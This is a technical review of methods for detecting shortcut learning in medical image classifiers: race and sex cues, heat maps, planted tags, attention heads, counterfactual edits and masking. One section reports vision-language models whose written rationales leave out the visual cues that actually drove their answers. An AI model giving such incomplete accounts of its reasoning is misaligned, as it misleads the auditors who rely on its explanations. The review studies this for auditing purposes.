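*Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* tested three models that estimate breast density from mammograms. Race could be predicted about equally well from all three, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.83, whether or not their training images included racial variation. So being able to predict race from a model doesn't show that the model learned to use race as a cue.

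Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tried to measure the difference between encoding a patient trait and using it. They took six existing image models, four trained on everyday pictures, one on biomedical images and one on chest X-rays. They subtracted from each model's activations the part that a linear formula could predict from a trait. Then they trained a new classifier on what was left and measured how much worse it detected ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs.

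| Trait | How readable it was (AUC) | Average loss in AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Of the three traits, heart failure was the hardest to read but mattered most, probably because it is closely linked to several of the findings. The strength of the association between a trait and a finding explained about half of the variation in these losses.

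This is good evidence that a classifier can do without a linear cue to sex or race, but weaker evidence that the original classifier did not use sex or race, because the researchers retrained it after the removal and it could have come to rely on other cues. The removal was also incomplete, since a more flexible network could still predict sex and race from what remained. When the researchers tried a nonlinear removal on five traits, sex and race again had the least effect, though it was not quite zero.

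Differences in accuracy between groups aren't enough to tell whether a cue is legitimate either. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that models for X-rays, eye images and skin images encode information about age, race and sex, and argues that this leads to unequal performance. Kim and colleagues found that removing race and related heart conditions did not narrow the gap between racial groups. The two studies may disagree partly because the first trained its networks for each disease, which gave them more opportunity to learn such cues, while the second used frozen models.

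Other differences between the groups can also produce a gap. Glocker and colleagues found that part of the disparity in error rates disappeared when they corrected for differences in the test patients, such as age and how common the disease was. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found a similar effect from chest drains. Models detected collapsed lungs less accurately in one sex than the other, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers balanced the test patients by whether they had a drain.

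### When a model may use race or sex

Sex affects the risk of some diseases, so the case for using it is the same as for using age in hip fractures. A model that can't take sex into account may give probabilities that are too high for one sex and too low for the other.

Using race as a cue is harder to defend. In one of the collections that Glocker and colleagues used, 16% of Black patients' X-rays were labeled as showing fluid around the lungs, compared with 27% of White patients' X-rays. A model that started from a lower probability for Black patients would fit these records better. But the Black patients were a few years younger on average, and they may have had X-rays for different reasons. If these differences explain the gap, the model should use age and the reason for the X-ray, since race only stands in for them. If doctors had overlooked fluid more often in Black patients, the model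 would learn to overlook it too, and a test with the same labels would count those misses as correct.

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, warn that reviewers can mistake such social causes for biology. Banerjee and colleagues add that radiologists usually can't check for misuse. If a model misclassified every Black patient, radiologists could not tell from the images that race was the reason.

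This objection is weaker for sex, which is normally in the patient's record. A developer can supply it as a separate input, so the doctor knows the model has already accounted for it. This makes double counting less likely, though the image part of the model may still use sex.

Even a hidden cue to race could be acceptable in an audit. An auditor has to compare racial groups to find out whether a hospital's model misses more disease in Black patients. If the hospital never recorded race, a network that estimates it from the X-rays could help reveal the problem, provided that nobody uses the estimate to decide a patient's treatment.

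## Whether an explanation shows what the model relies on

Whether a model may use race or a chest drain as a cue matters only if the model does use it. As evidence of use, researchers cite findings that the model encodes the cue, that part of the model attends to it, or that the output depends on it, but only the last means that the model relies on the cue.

Some chest X-rays have the word "PORTABLE" in the corner. A model encodes the word if its activations are enough to tell which X-rays have it, and relies on the word if erasing only the word changes the output. Part of the model attends to the word if it gives that corner a large weight when combining information from different places in the image.

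A model must encode a cue somewhere to rely on it, but it can also encode cues it doesn't use, as with the two uncorrelated features in the example about race. Attention to a cue doesn't show that the model relies on it either, because later parts of the network may discard what an earlier part picked up. A model can also rely on a blur that covers the whole film without any part of the model focusing on one spot.

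Even showing that a model encodes an attribute is harder than it sounds. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 detectors to the activations of seven image models on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. Depending on the model, 6 to 8 detectors flagged the patient's sex. But three of the 13 also flagged a cue every time on artificial data that contained none. Of the other 10, only 3 to 5 flagged sex. The detectors that look for a simple linear trace found sex but missed race, which several others flagged.

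### What a heat map measures

Many heat maps start from the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as one pixel changes. The value for pixel $i$ is

$$H_i=\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's score for a label on image $x$. Raw gradients look noisy, so a method called SmoothGrad averages them over copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated gradients adds them up while the image gradually emerges from a blank one. Guided backpropagation traces the score back through the network and drops negative signals on the way, which gives a sharper picture. Grad-CAM uses the coarse grid of activations in a late layer. SHAP, a relative of LIME, also works by hiding patches of the image.

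All of these methods give one number per pixel or patch. A map that highlights a mole would look much the same whether the model was using the mole's colour, texture, size or ragged edge. The gradient helps little because it describes the effect of tiny changes to single pixels, whereas size and texture depend on many pixels together.

*Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) applied Grad-CAM and SHAP to melanoma classifiers. The maps for one model with an AUC of 0.85 highlighted the dark corners of the photographs, which have nothing to do with the skin. The paper suggests ignoring a prediction when the map clearly highlights an irrelevant region, but warns that a map highlighting the lesion doesn't justify trusting the prediction.

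### Planting a cue to test the explanations

In the husky study, the researchers knew about the snow before they looked at any explanation. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations also help someone who doesn't know what to look for.

They used three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. In the training images for one class, they planted a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they added the hospital tag "MGH" to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

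They then had to make sure that a model had learned the planted cue. They took images without the cue that the model did not assign to the cue's class $j$, added the cue, and counted how many moved into that class:

$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(\hat y(x+\text{cue})=j \,\big|\, \hat y(x)\neq j\big)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's prediction. They called a model "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. They established reliance by editing images, before computing any explanations.

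They compared the two kinds of model in three ways:

- **Detection of a known cue.** On images with the cue, how closely does the spurious model's explanation match an ideal one that marks only the cue?
- **Cause for concern.** On images without the cue, how similar are the explanations of the spurious and the normal model? If they are very similar, an auditor whose images happen to lack the cue will notice nothing.
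- **False alarms.** On images with the cue, how closely does the normal model's explanation match the one that marks only the cue?

For heat maps, they used a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the tag with two of the four gradient methods they tried:

| Task | Plain gradient: model relies on tag | Plain gradient: model ignores tag | Guided backpropagation: model relies on tag | Guided backpropagation: model ignores tag |
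|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog breed | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they marked it nearly as well when the model ignored it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient singled out the tag slightly more for the normal model than for the spurious one. An auditor usually has only one model and would see the tag highlighted either way. These methods may highlight sharp edges whatever the model has learned.

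On hand X-rays without the tag, the similarity between the two models' maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal an unknown cue. The maps did differ, since 0.35 is weak similarity on their scale, but an auditor has no normal version of the model for comparison, and an odd-looking map of a hand wouldn't lead them to suspect a tag that isn't in the picture. With the blurred background, every heat-map method performed poorly even when the cue was known.

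The second kind of explanation was TCAV, the concept score that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced. When given examples of the cue as a concept, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When tested with only ordinary medical concepts, its scores for the spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

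The third kind ranks the training images by their estimated influence on an answer. When the model relied on a cue in the test image, more of the top-ranked training images also contained that cue. The auditor still has to choose a test image with the cue and notice what the top-ranked images have in common.

Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of them had learned beforehand which misleading cues were possible. The median ratings were:

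| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who knew about the possible cues and saw concept scores rejected the spurious model. Among people who had not been told about the cues, heat maps and concept scores lowered the spurious model's rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4. These people were right to doubt the spurious model more, but a rating of 3 would probably not stop a hospital from using it. The training images lowered both ratings equally, so they made people more suspicious without helping them tell the models apart.

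Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend these methods for confirming a suspicion about a visible cue. The auditor should explain images that contain the cue, for the class associated with it.

### Traces that people can't see

The same year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information about unknown cues than people can see. They replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each of three planted cues (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models that relied on the cue and 100 that did not, all on images of simple computer-drawn shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then judged from a single explanation whether one of the remaining models relied on the cue. Guessing would be right half the time.

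With heat maps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and at least 98.7% of the time on the other. It was right 68% to 89% of the time with influential training images, and 57% to 74% with concepts. On the second set of shapes, it identified the model from heat maps at least 98% of the time even when the image lacked the cue and belonged to a class that had never had it.

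That last result is better than the classifier achieved with ideal heat maps. Cardozo and colleagues built these maps to mark the cue's position when the model uses the cue, and the shape otherwise. On images of this kind, the ideal maps gave the classifier no information, and it was right 49% of the time. With real maps, it must have picked up some subtler trace, possibly a side effect of training on altered images. It also learned from 140 models whose reliance on that cue was known, and an auditor with one model and no suspected cue would have no such training data.

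They also criticise the similarity measure used in the earlier study. When they tested how well heat maps detected a known cue, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 and the ideal map scored 1.000. Such a small gap would make the measure nearly worthless, but Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity below 0.001 between two images of random noise, so the two groups probably computed or scaled it differently.

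Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, returned to X-rays and tested a wider range of explanation methods. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert films. In up to 100% of the positive films, they added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted strip hiding the lower part of the image. The test films had the same cue in the same proportion, so the classifiers' AUC rose as the contamination increased, and reached almost 1.

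They then picked films where adding the cue flipped the prediction, and measured the share of the cue's pixels that fell in the 10% of pixels the explanation highlighted most. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model had learned the cue, which is consistent with the false alarms in the earlier study. SHAP did best among the methods that work on an existing model. It was excellent at finding the tag, which fits inside one of its patches, but much worse at finding the long thin lines.

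Attri-Net performed best overall. This network produces a map for each disease and then computes its answer from those maps with a simple weighted formula. Because the maps are part of the calculation, they can't diverge from the answer as an approximation made afterwards can. Attri-Net was also the only method that showed the bright lines in a form people could recognise.

A follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), produced one picture per disease summarising the features the network relies on across all patients. When the network was trained on X-rays with a planted tag reading "CXR-ROOM1", the text was legible in the picture for an enlarged heart and faintly visible in the one for fluid in the lungs. An auditor would very likely notice it without already suspecting a tag. But Attri-Net explains only its own predictions, so a hospital can't use it on a classifier it has already bought.

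Sun and colleagues knew where the cue was when they scored the maps, and they left tests with human readers to future work. Their ranking therefore helps an auditor choose a method, but it doesn't contradict the finding that people miss cues they aren't looking for.

### Putting a name to the cue

Newer methods try to name in words the property that a heat map leaves out. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) needs only the probabilities that a classifier returns. A language model writes a short description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier scores the picture for the chosen label. The language model then revises the description according to whether the score went up or down, for up to 1,000 rounds. Each round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so a label can take up to four hours. The method also takes single words from the best descriptions and keeps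 those that score highest on their own. For "dog sled", these might include huskies, snow and people in winter clothing.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether this method finds known shortcuts in Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. A second model described the pictures that scored highest, and the most frequent words included "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds. To check the words, they used them to sort the training pictures into groups, then retrained the classifier to do well on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy reached 88.6% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, where it matched a method that had been given the true groups.

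So the words are useful for finding the pictures that a classifier gets wrong. It is less certain that each word names something the classifier relies on. If the image generator tends to draw land birds on branches, "branch" will appear often even if the classifier doesn't use branches. The search for shortcuts also started from a hint, "a picture of a bird". In medicine, the generator would have to draw convincing X-rays, and there may be no words for the subtle differences between two hospitals' X-rays.

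Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, first explain single recordings by masking short segments to find which ones matter to the classifier. They then silence all but the most important tenth, and six audio-language models describe what is left. A language model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings per label into a few concepts and keeps those that at least three of the six models support.

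They trained classifiers on recordings in which the target sound always came with another sound. Recall (averaged over the target and the other sounds) then showed whether a classifier had learned the shortcut, because it fell when the second sound was missing:

| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with the accompanying sound | Recall without it | Accompanying sound among the concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
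| Applause and laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Yes: "laughter" |
| Car and male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Yes: "male speech" |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Yes: "speaking" |
| Bird and wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Partly: "continuous sound" |
| Dog and clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | No, and the classifier had not learned it |

This is a better result than the heat maps gave, since nobody told the system which sounds to look for and it did not list the clock. But the list of concepts contains errors. The audio models wrongly detected an explosion in applause and sneezing in a small dog's bark. For a classifier trained on applause without laughter, the list included "beep", which Bolaños and colleagues trace to music that the masking had cut off. They count such unexpected concepts as a strength because these might be further shortcuts, but they did not test whether the classifier's answers depend on them.

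### An attention head fixed on the corner

Other researchers look for shortcuts in the parts of a model. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined a network that divides each image into 196 patches and combines information from them with 144 components called attention heads. Each head gives every patch a weight, and patches with larger weights contribute more to its output.

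One attention head stood out because, on the first chest X-ray examined, it put 34.6% of its weight on a single patch in the top left corner, which contained the text "D CLINO". An even spread would have given each patch 0.5%. In 123 of 200 X-rays (62%) from a COVID-19 collection, the head gave the average patch in that corner more than twice the weight of the average patch in the centre, where the lungs are. The corner patches in those 123 X-rays got an average of 1.6% each, so the first X-ray was an extreme case. The head favoured the corner in 79% of NIH X-rays.

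Muhumuza and Kalenzi tested whether the text was responsible by painting over the corner with texture from its surroundings. The weight on the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in the 123 films and hardly changed in the other 77.

They next tested whether the head affects diagnoses by switching it off in someone else's classifier, the same type of network fine-tuned on CheXpert. The prediction changed for 4.9% of the films where the head had favoured the corner and 5.2% of the others. Switching off two more heads as well raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. In a second classifier, switching off the original head changed one prediction out of 200. So removing the head had no specific effect on the films with corner text.

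Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network spreads information about the text over many parts, so the remaining parts make up for the missing heads. They think the classifier has a weakness that testing its outputs can't reveal but that could emerge at a hospital with different labels.

Alternatively, the classifier may not depend on the text. Switching off a head would then change a few predictions at random, whether or not a film has text in the corner. The result is consistent with both explanations, so it doesn't show which is right. The researchers argue that the painted-over films rule out this second explanation, but they used those films only to measure attention, and a head can attend to text that the rest of the network ignores.

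Several details make the alternative plausible. They found the head in a network trained only on everyday photographs, so it can't have developed as a shortcut for diagnosing X-rays. The head also responded to a plain grey rectangle in the corner, which suggests that it responds to contrast. When they trained the network further on 200 X-rays, the share of films where the head favoured the corner rose from 61.5% to 62.5%. They take this as a sign that the text is useful for the task and that training reinforced the head's response to it, but training would also barely change the head if the task made no use of it.

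The redundancy test was also weak. The researchers chose the two extra heads because they focused on few patches, but did not show that they focused on text. The first classifier was trained on CheXpert, so even if it had learned to use that hospital's labels, it might not react to text on films from elsewhere. The 4.9% and 5.2% figures represent six and four films, too few to detect a moderate difference.

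The deciding test is to run the painted-over films through the classifier and compare its predictions with those for the original films. This test can detect reliance even if the information is spread over many heads, because erasing the text removes it from all of them. If the predictions change more than they do after painting over an equally large area without text, the classifier relies on the text and the first explanation is right. If they don't, the head's attention to the corner did not affect the diagnosis of these films. Running the same test on a classifier deliberately trained on films where the text predicts the disease would help confirm that the test can detect reliance.

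### What written rationales leave out

A model that takes both images and text can be asked for its reasons directly. In the experiment with coloured polygons, Qwen2.5-VL-7B usually followed misleading marks in the picture without mentioning them. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues added a written hint that endorsed the same wrong option, the model chose that option in 49 of 50 cases, up from 44. In 35 of those 49 cases, the rationale mentioned the hint and left out the marks. The model still seemed more open about its reasons, because the number of wrong answers whose rationale mentioned neither cue fell from 40 to 6.

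Asking the model to disclose more didn't make it more reliable either. On 40 of the pictures, Rahimiakbar and colleagues told it to list its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. The model then mentioned a cue with every wrong answer, but it still followed the cues 39 times, as often as before. The model may name a cue it rejected or one it followed, so an auditor has to check the answer as well as the rationale.

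In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested whether medical models' answers follow from their written reasoning. They took the reasoning that LLaVA-Med and MedGemma had written about radiology images and changed one clinical detail, such as the side of the body or whether a finding was present. Then they made the model continue from the edited text to an answer. The answer changed to match the edit in 73.5% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. Both models followed changes to the side of the body least often.

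When Bhowal and colleagues presented the same text as outside evidence, the rate at which LLaVA-Med followed the edit fell sharply, to 33.3%. MedGemma's rate fell much less, to 55.9%.

In most cases, then, the written reasoning affects the answer. But this doesn't show that the reasoning names the cue in the image that led to the answer. Suppose a model recognises a portable film and therefore writes, "The right lung looks cloudy, so the patient has pneumonia." Editing "cloudy" to "clear" would change the answer, so the rationale would pass the test without mentioning the type of film.

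Asking a model for a rationale can also change the behaviour the auditor wants to explain. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) reports that medical and general models often answer questions about medical images less accurately when they reason step by step than when they answer directly. If a hospital uses the direct answers, a rationale obtained by asking for step-by-step reasoning may describe a process the model didn't use for those answers, and that process may lead to a different answer.

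*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist) proposes a way to check whether a medical model's answer depends on the image its rationale describes. The models get the same question with the real image, a blank image and an image from another case, and the check counts how often a model describes visual findings even though its answer is the same for all three. If a model reports a shadow on the left lung but would have given the same diagnosis for a blank image, it did not get the diagnosis from the shadow. It may have relied on the wording of the question, and its rationale need not mention that.

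## Changing the cue and watching the prediction

Replacing an X-ray with a blank image shows whether a model's answer depends on the X-ray at all. To test whether the answer depends on one cue, such as the word "PORTABLE" in the corner, an auditor has to change only that cue and run the model again.

The simplest way to change the cue is to remove it. The auditor collects films that show the word, paints over it with texture from the surrounding area and records how far each score falls. She can also insert the word into films that lack it and record how far the scores rise. Winkler and colleagues inserted a cue when they inked real moles.

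In a swap, the auditor exchanges the corners of a sick patient's film and a healthy patient's film, as DeGrave and colleagues did with laterality markers. Both corners then consist of pixels from a real film.

In masking, a more drastic test, the auditor covers either everything except the cue or everything a doctor would need for the diagnosis, then checks whether the model still separates sick patients from healthy ones. If it does, whatever remains visible is enough for the model to tell them apart.

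Any edit to the cue also disturbs the image in unrelated ways, so each test needs a comparison, such as painting over an empty patch of the same size. Testing both the addition and the removal of the cue also helps, because a score already close to 0 or 1 can't move much further in that direction.

### A worked example with four scores

Suppose an auditor has films of 100 sick and 100 healthy patients. For each patient she has one version with the cue and one without it, and she averages the model's scores:

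| | With cue | Without cue | Effect of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Healthy | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Effect of the disease | 0.45 | 0.60 | |

The cue raises the average score by 0.20 in sick patients and 0.35 in healthy ones, or 0.275 on average. The disease raises the score by 0.45 when the cue is present and 0.60 when it is absent, or 0.525 on average. The model responds about twice as strongly to the disease as to the cue.

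The estimate of the cue's effect is more trustworthy than the estimate of the disease's effect. The auditor estimates the cue's effect by comparing each film with its edited copy, but for the disease she compares different people, who may also differ in age or weight.

If the hospital flags every patient who scores above 0.5, the average healthy patient stays below the threshold even with the cue, and the average sick patient stays above it even without it. But if the hospital lowered the threshold to 0.4 to miss fewer cases, the cue alone would push the average healthy patient above it.

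Averages can hide false alarms. If 80 of the healthy patients score 0.35 with the cue and the other 20 score 0.85, the average is still 0.45, but 20 people get a wrong diagnosis. So the auditor should also count how many predictions cross the threshold.

### Generators that start from the prediction

Researchers train generative models to make edits that are much harder than painting over a word, such as removing a pacemaker and its wires or turning a bedside X-ray into one of a standing patient. Two older methods illustrate the main mechanisms. Both start from the classifier's output and search for changes to the image that would alter that output, so they can reveal a cue that nobody suspected.

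Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, train a generator to make a series of altered copies in which the classifier's output rises or falls step by step. An encoder compresses the image $x$ into a list of numbers. The generator turns this list and a requested step $\delta$ into a new image $x_\delta$. Training pushes the generator towards three goals:

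1. The new image should look real. A second network learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it.
2. The classifier $f$ should respond by the requested amount, so that $f(x_\delta) \approx f(x) + \delta$.
3. Reversing the step should bring back the original image, and a step of zero should leave it unchanged.

The generator therefore learns to change whatever affects the classifier's output and to keep enough of the rest to rebuild the original. In copies generated for a classifier of enlarged hearts, the heart grew as the classifier's score rose.

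Singla and colleagues also trained a smile classifier on photographs in which all the smiling people were men. When the generator made faces look less smiling to this classifier, a separate gender classifier detected a change of gender in 35% of the copies, compared with 8% for a smile classifier trained on balanced photographs. Online workers rarely noticed the change of gender. When they could answer "smile" or "smile and gender", they chose the second for only 12.5% of the biased classifier's images.

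*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which trains a generator first and looks for changes afterwards. The generator builds each image from a set of numbers called style coordinates, many of which control a single visible property, such as the size of a cat's pupils. During training, the generator only has to rebuild images so that they look real, resemble the originals and get nearly the same output from the classifier. Without the last requirement, it might draw convincing retinas but leave out the small lesions that the classifier uses.

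After training, a search program changes one coordinate at a time in many images and averages the effect on the classifier's output. It keeps the coordinate with the largest average effect, sets aside the images where that coordinate had a large effect, and repeats the search on the remaining images.

Progressive exaggeration changes everything that affects the output at once, so a person's smile and gender can change together, and the viewer has to work out which one mattered. StylEx measures the effect of each coordinate separately, but a person still has to look at the pictures to say what each one represents. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) applied a similar method to chest X-ray models and asked radiologists whether the changes were clinically relevant.

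### Generators that start from the cue

An auditor who already suspects a cue needs an image editor that changes that cue, regardless of how the change affects the model's score. Many recent editors are diffusion models, which learn to produce an image by gradually removing noise.

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, add noise to an X-ray and then remove the noise gradually, using a classifier that recognises the cue, such as a pacemaker, to steer the image towards one it would label "no pacemaker". Partway through, the program also starts marking the regions that have changed most and restoring everything else from the original.

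To check that such edits measure reliance, they trained diagnostic classifiers on films where 100%, 75% or 50% of the sick patients had a device. The last set was balanced, so the device said nothing about the disease. They then added or removed the device in a balanced set of test films. The last column gives the average size of the change in score, ignoring its direction:

| Diagnosis and device | Sick patients with the device in training | AUC on films like the training set | AUC on balanced films | Change in score |
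|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

The scores moved more when the training data were more biased, as they should. But editing the pacemaker also moved the balanced classifier's scores, by 0.12 on average. When Weng and colleagues took direction into account, the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, so the changes probably came from imperfections in the edits. An auditor with only one classifier could mistake such changes for reliance on pacemakers, and should look at their direction as well as their size.

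Removal and insertion can also give different results. For the classifier most biased towards drains, inserting a drain raised the score by 0.22 on average, while removing one lowered it by only 0.04. Someone who tested only removal might have concluded that the classifier hardly used drains. Removal may have had so little effect because the edits left traces of the drain.

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) edit the X-ray view, which affects the whole film. They trained their generator on one hospital's X-rays and then adapted it to the NIH collection. They used it to test ten groups of classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs. Each group was trained on NIH films with a stronger link between fluid and the back-to-front view than the group before. With the weakest link, 17.9% of back-to-front films and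 9.9% of front-to-back films showed fluid. With the strongest, 81.0% and 0.6% did.

Changing the view altered 11% of the predictions at the weakest setting and 47% at the strongest. When films were instead flipped, shifted slightly or adjusted in brightness as a control, the share of predictions that changed was about the same at every setting. The classifiers' AUC on real films was between 0.72 and 0.84 throughout.

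### What can invalidate a test

An edit may change several things at once. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) adds a disease to a chest X-ray from a written prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". Two radiology readers found the requested disease in 89–99% of the edited films for six of the eight diseases tested. But they also found an enlarged heart in 35–50% of the films for most prompts for other diseases, and in 92% when the prompt asked for fluid in the lungs.

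Cooke and colleagues then added one disease at a time to normal films and ran four existing models on the edited films. The models' scores for other diseases changed too, which Cooke and colleagues interpret as shortcut learning. But for enlarged hearts, at least, a higher score may have been correct.

Editing the view has a similar problem, since it may add or remove fluid. When Xing and colleagues changed the view with one version of their generator, a separate classifier gave the same answer about fluid as before the edit for only 73% of the films. That classifier makes mistakes, but if some edits did add or remove fluid, some of the changed predictions were justified.

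A generator can also learn the correlation the auditor wants to break. If most patients with a pacemaker in its training X-rays have a large heart, the generator may also shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker. Weng and colleagues reduce this risk by using only sick patients to train the classifier that recognises pacemakers.

Unrealistic images are a different problem, because a model's response to a film that no scanner could produce is weak evidence of how it responds to real patients' films. Cooke's readers judged 93% of the edited films realistic, but the study included no real films for comparison. Cooke and colleagues also acknowledge that the edits may leave traces that people can't see. Singla and colleagues' edits to X-rays preserved the size and shape of the lungs, but often not of the collarbones.

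Even covering a cue with a simple grey patch is risky. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) criticises methods that cover a feature with preset values because the resulting images are implausible. A patch can also be a cue itself, as it was for the attention head that responded to a plain grey rectangle in the corner. If an auditor covers "PORTABLE" with a grey box and the score changes, she should put the same box on films that never had the word. If their scores change as much, the box is probably the cause.

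Some cues are physically tied to the disease or its signs. The heart looks larger on a front-to-back film, so an edit that changes the view should also change the heart's apparent size, which is the main sign of an enlarged heart. An edit that leaves the size unchanged produces a physically wrong film. The auditor therefore can't measure the effect of the view alone and can only report the combined effect of changing the view and the heart's apparent size.

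If the developer trained the model on edits from a generator, the auditor should use a different generator. The model may have learned to give consistent answers on those edits without relying less on the cue in general. Xing and colleagues used separate generators for training and auditing to avoid this problem.

### Diagnosing lungs that aren't there

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) applied the masking test to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection. They made five versions of the images. One version was complete, two hid the lungs and two showed only the lungs. In each pair, one mask followed the outline of the lungs and the other was a rectangle around them. They trained networks on each version to detect five conditions and tested them on all five versions.

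Networks trained and tested on X-rays with a rectangle covering the lungs still detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74. A simple formula using only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view reached 0.60, so the area around the lungs contains cues to pneumonia beyond those three facts. This doesn't show that an ordinary network uses those cues, because a network trained without the lungs has to rely on the rest of the image.

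The networks trained on complete films are better evidence. For all five conditions, they did better when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible. When the mask hid everything outside the outline of the lungs, their AUC for some conditions, including pneumonia, was close to or below 0.5.

A radiology resident with five years of experience also examined 75 films, 15 from each version. The films without lungs contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and he found two. One was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when a mask covers only the lungs.

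The comparison between "no lungs" and "only lungs" is weaker evidence of shortcuts than it seems. A mask that shows only the lungs hides most of the heart and can hide the space where fluid collects. When Sourget and colleagues widened the visible area, the networks recovered most of their accuracy, which suggests that they used something close to the lungs. Lungs cut out of a film also look very different from the networks' training data. But none of this explains how the networks could detect pneumonia in films without lungs when the resident couldn't.

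In a second experiment, Sourget and colleagues used 1,345 photographs of the retina to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors recognise from the optic disc. Networks trained and tested on images of the disc alone had an AUC of 0.78, while those trained and tested without it had an AUC of 0.58 or lower, as one would expect if a model uses the disc to detect the disease.

When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the masks for only one group, healthy or sick, the networks trained on discs could reach an AUC of 1.0. They conclude that disc size influences the networks, although size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. The networks may instead have responded to the edge of the mask, since enlarging the mask doesn't enlarge the disc.

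### The same scores in two hospitals

When a valid edit changes the output, the model relies on the cue, but this does not show whether it should. Suppose the cue in the example with four scores is a portable film, and the model is used in hospital A, where such a film has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the type of film is otherwise unrelated to the evidence in the lungs, a model that weighed it correctly would multiply the odds of disease by 4.

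For the average sick patient, the cue raises the score from 0.70 to 0.90, which multiplies the odds by about 3.9:

$$\frac{0.90/0.10}{0.70/0.30}\approx 3.9$$

For the average healthy patient, the cue raises the score from 0.10 to 0.45, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. This check is rough, because the odds of an average score are not the average of the patients' odds. But it suggests the model gives the cue about the right weight in sick patients and too much in healthy ones.

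In hospital B, where the right factor is 1, the same films would produce the same four scores. To judge whether the reliance is legitimate, the auditor also needs evidence about the patients and the model's purpose.

### Whether the link holds elsewhere and later

The most useful evidence about the patients comes from records with reliable diagnoses and doesn't require the model. The auditor counts how often the cue appears in sick and healthy patients and calculates the likelihood ratio for each hospital and period. If the ratio differs between hospitals, no fixed weight for the cue can be right in all of them.

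This is harder in a small hospital. Suppose 12 of its 20 sick patients and 27 of its 180 healthy patients have portable films. The likelihood ratio is again 4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4 to 6.6. That is enough data to show that the cue is informative, but too little to determine precisely how much weight it deserves.

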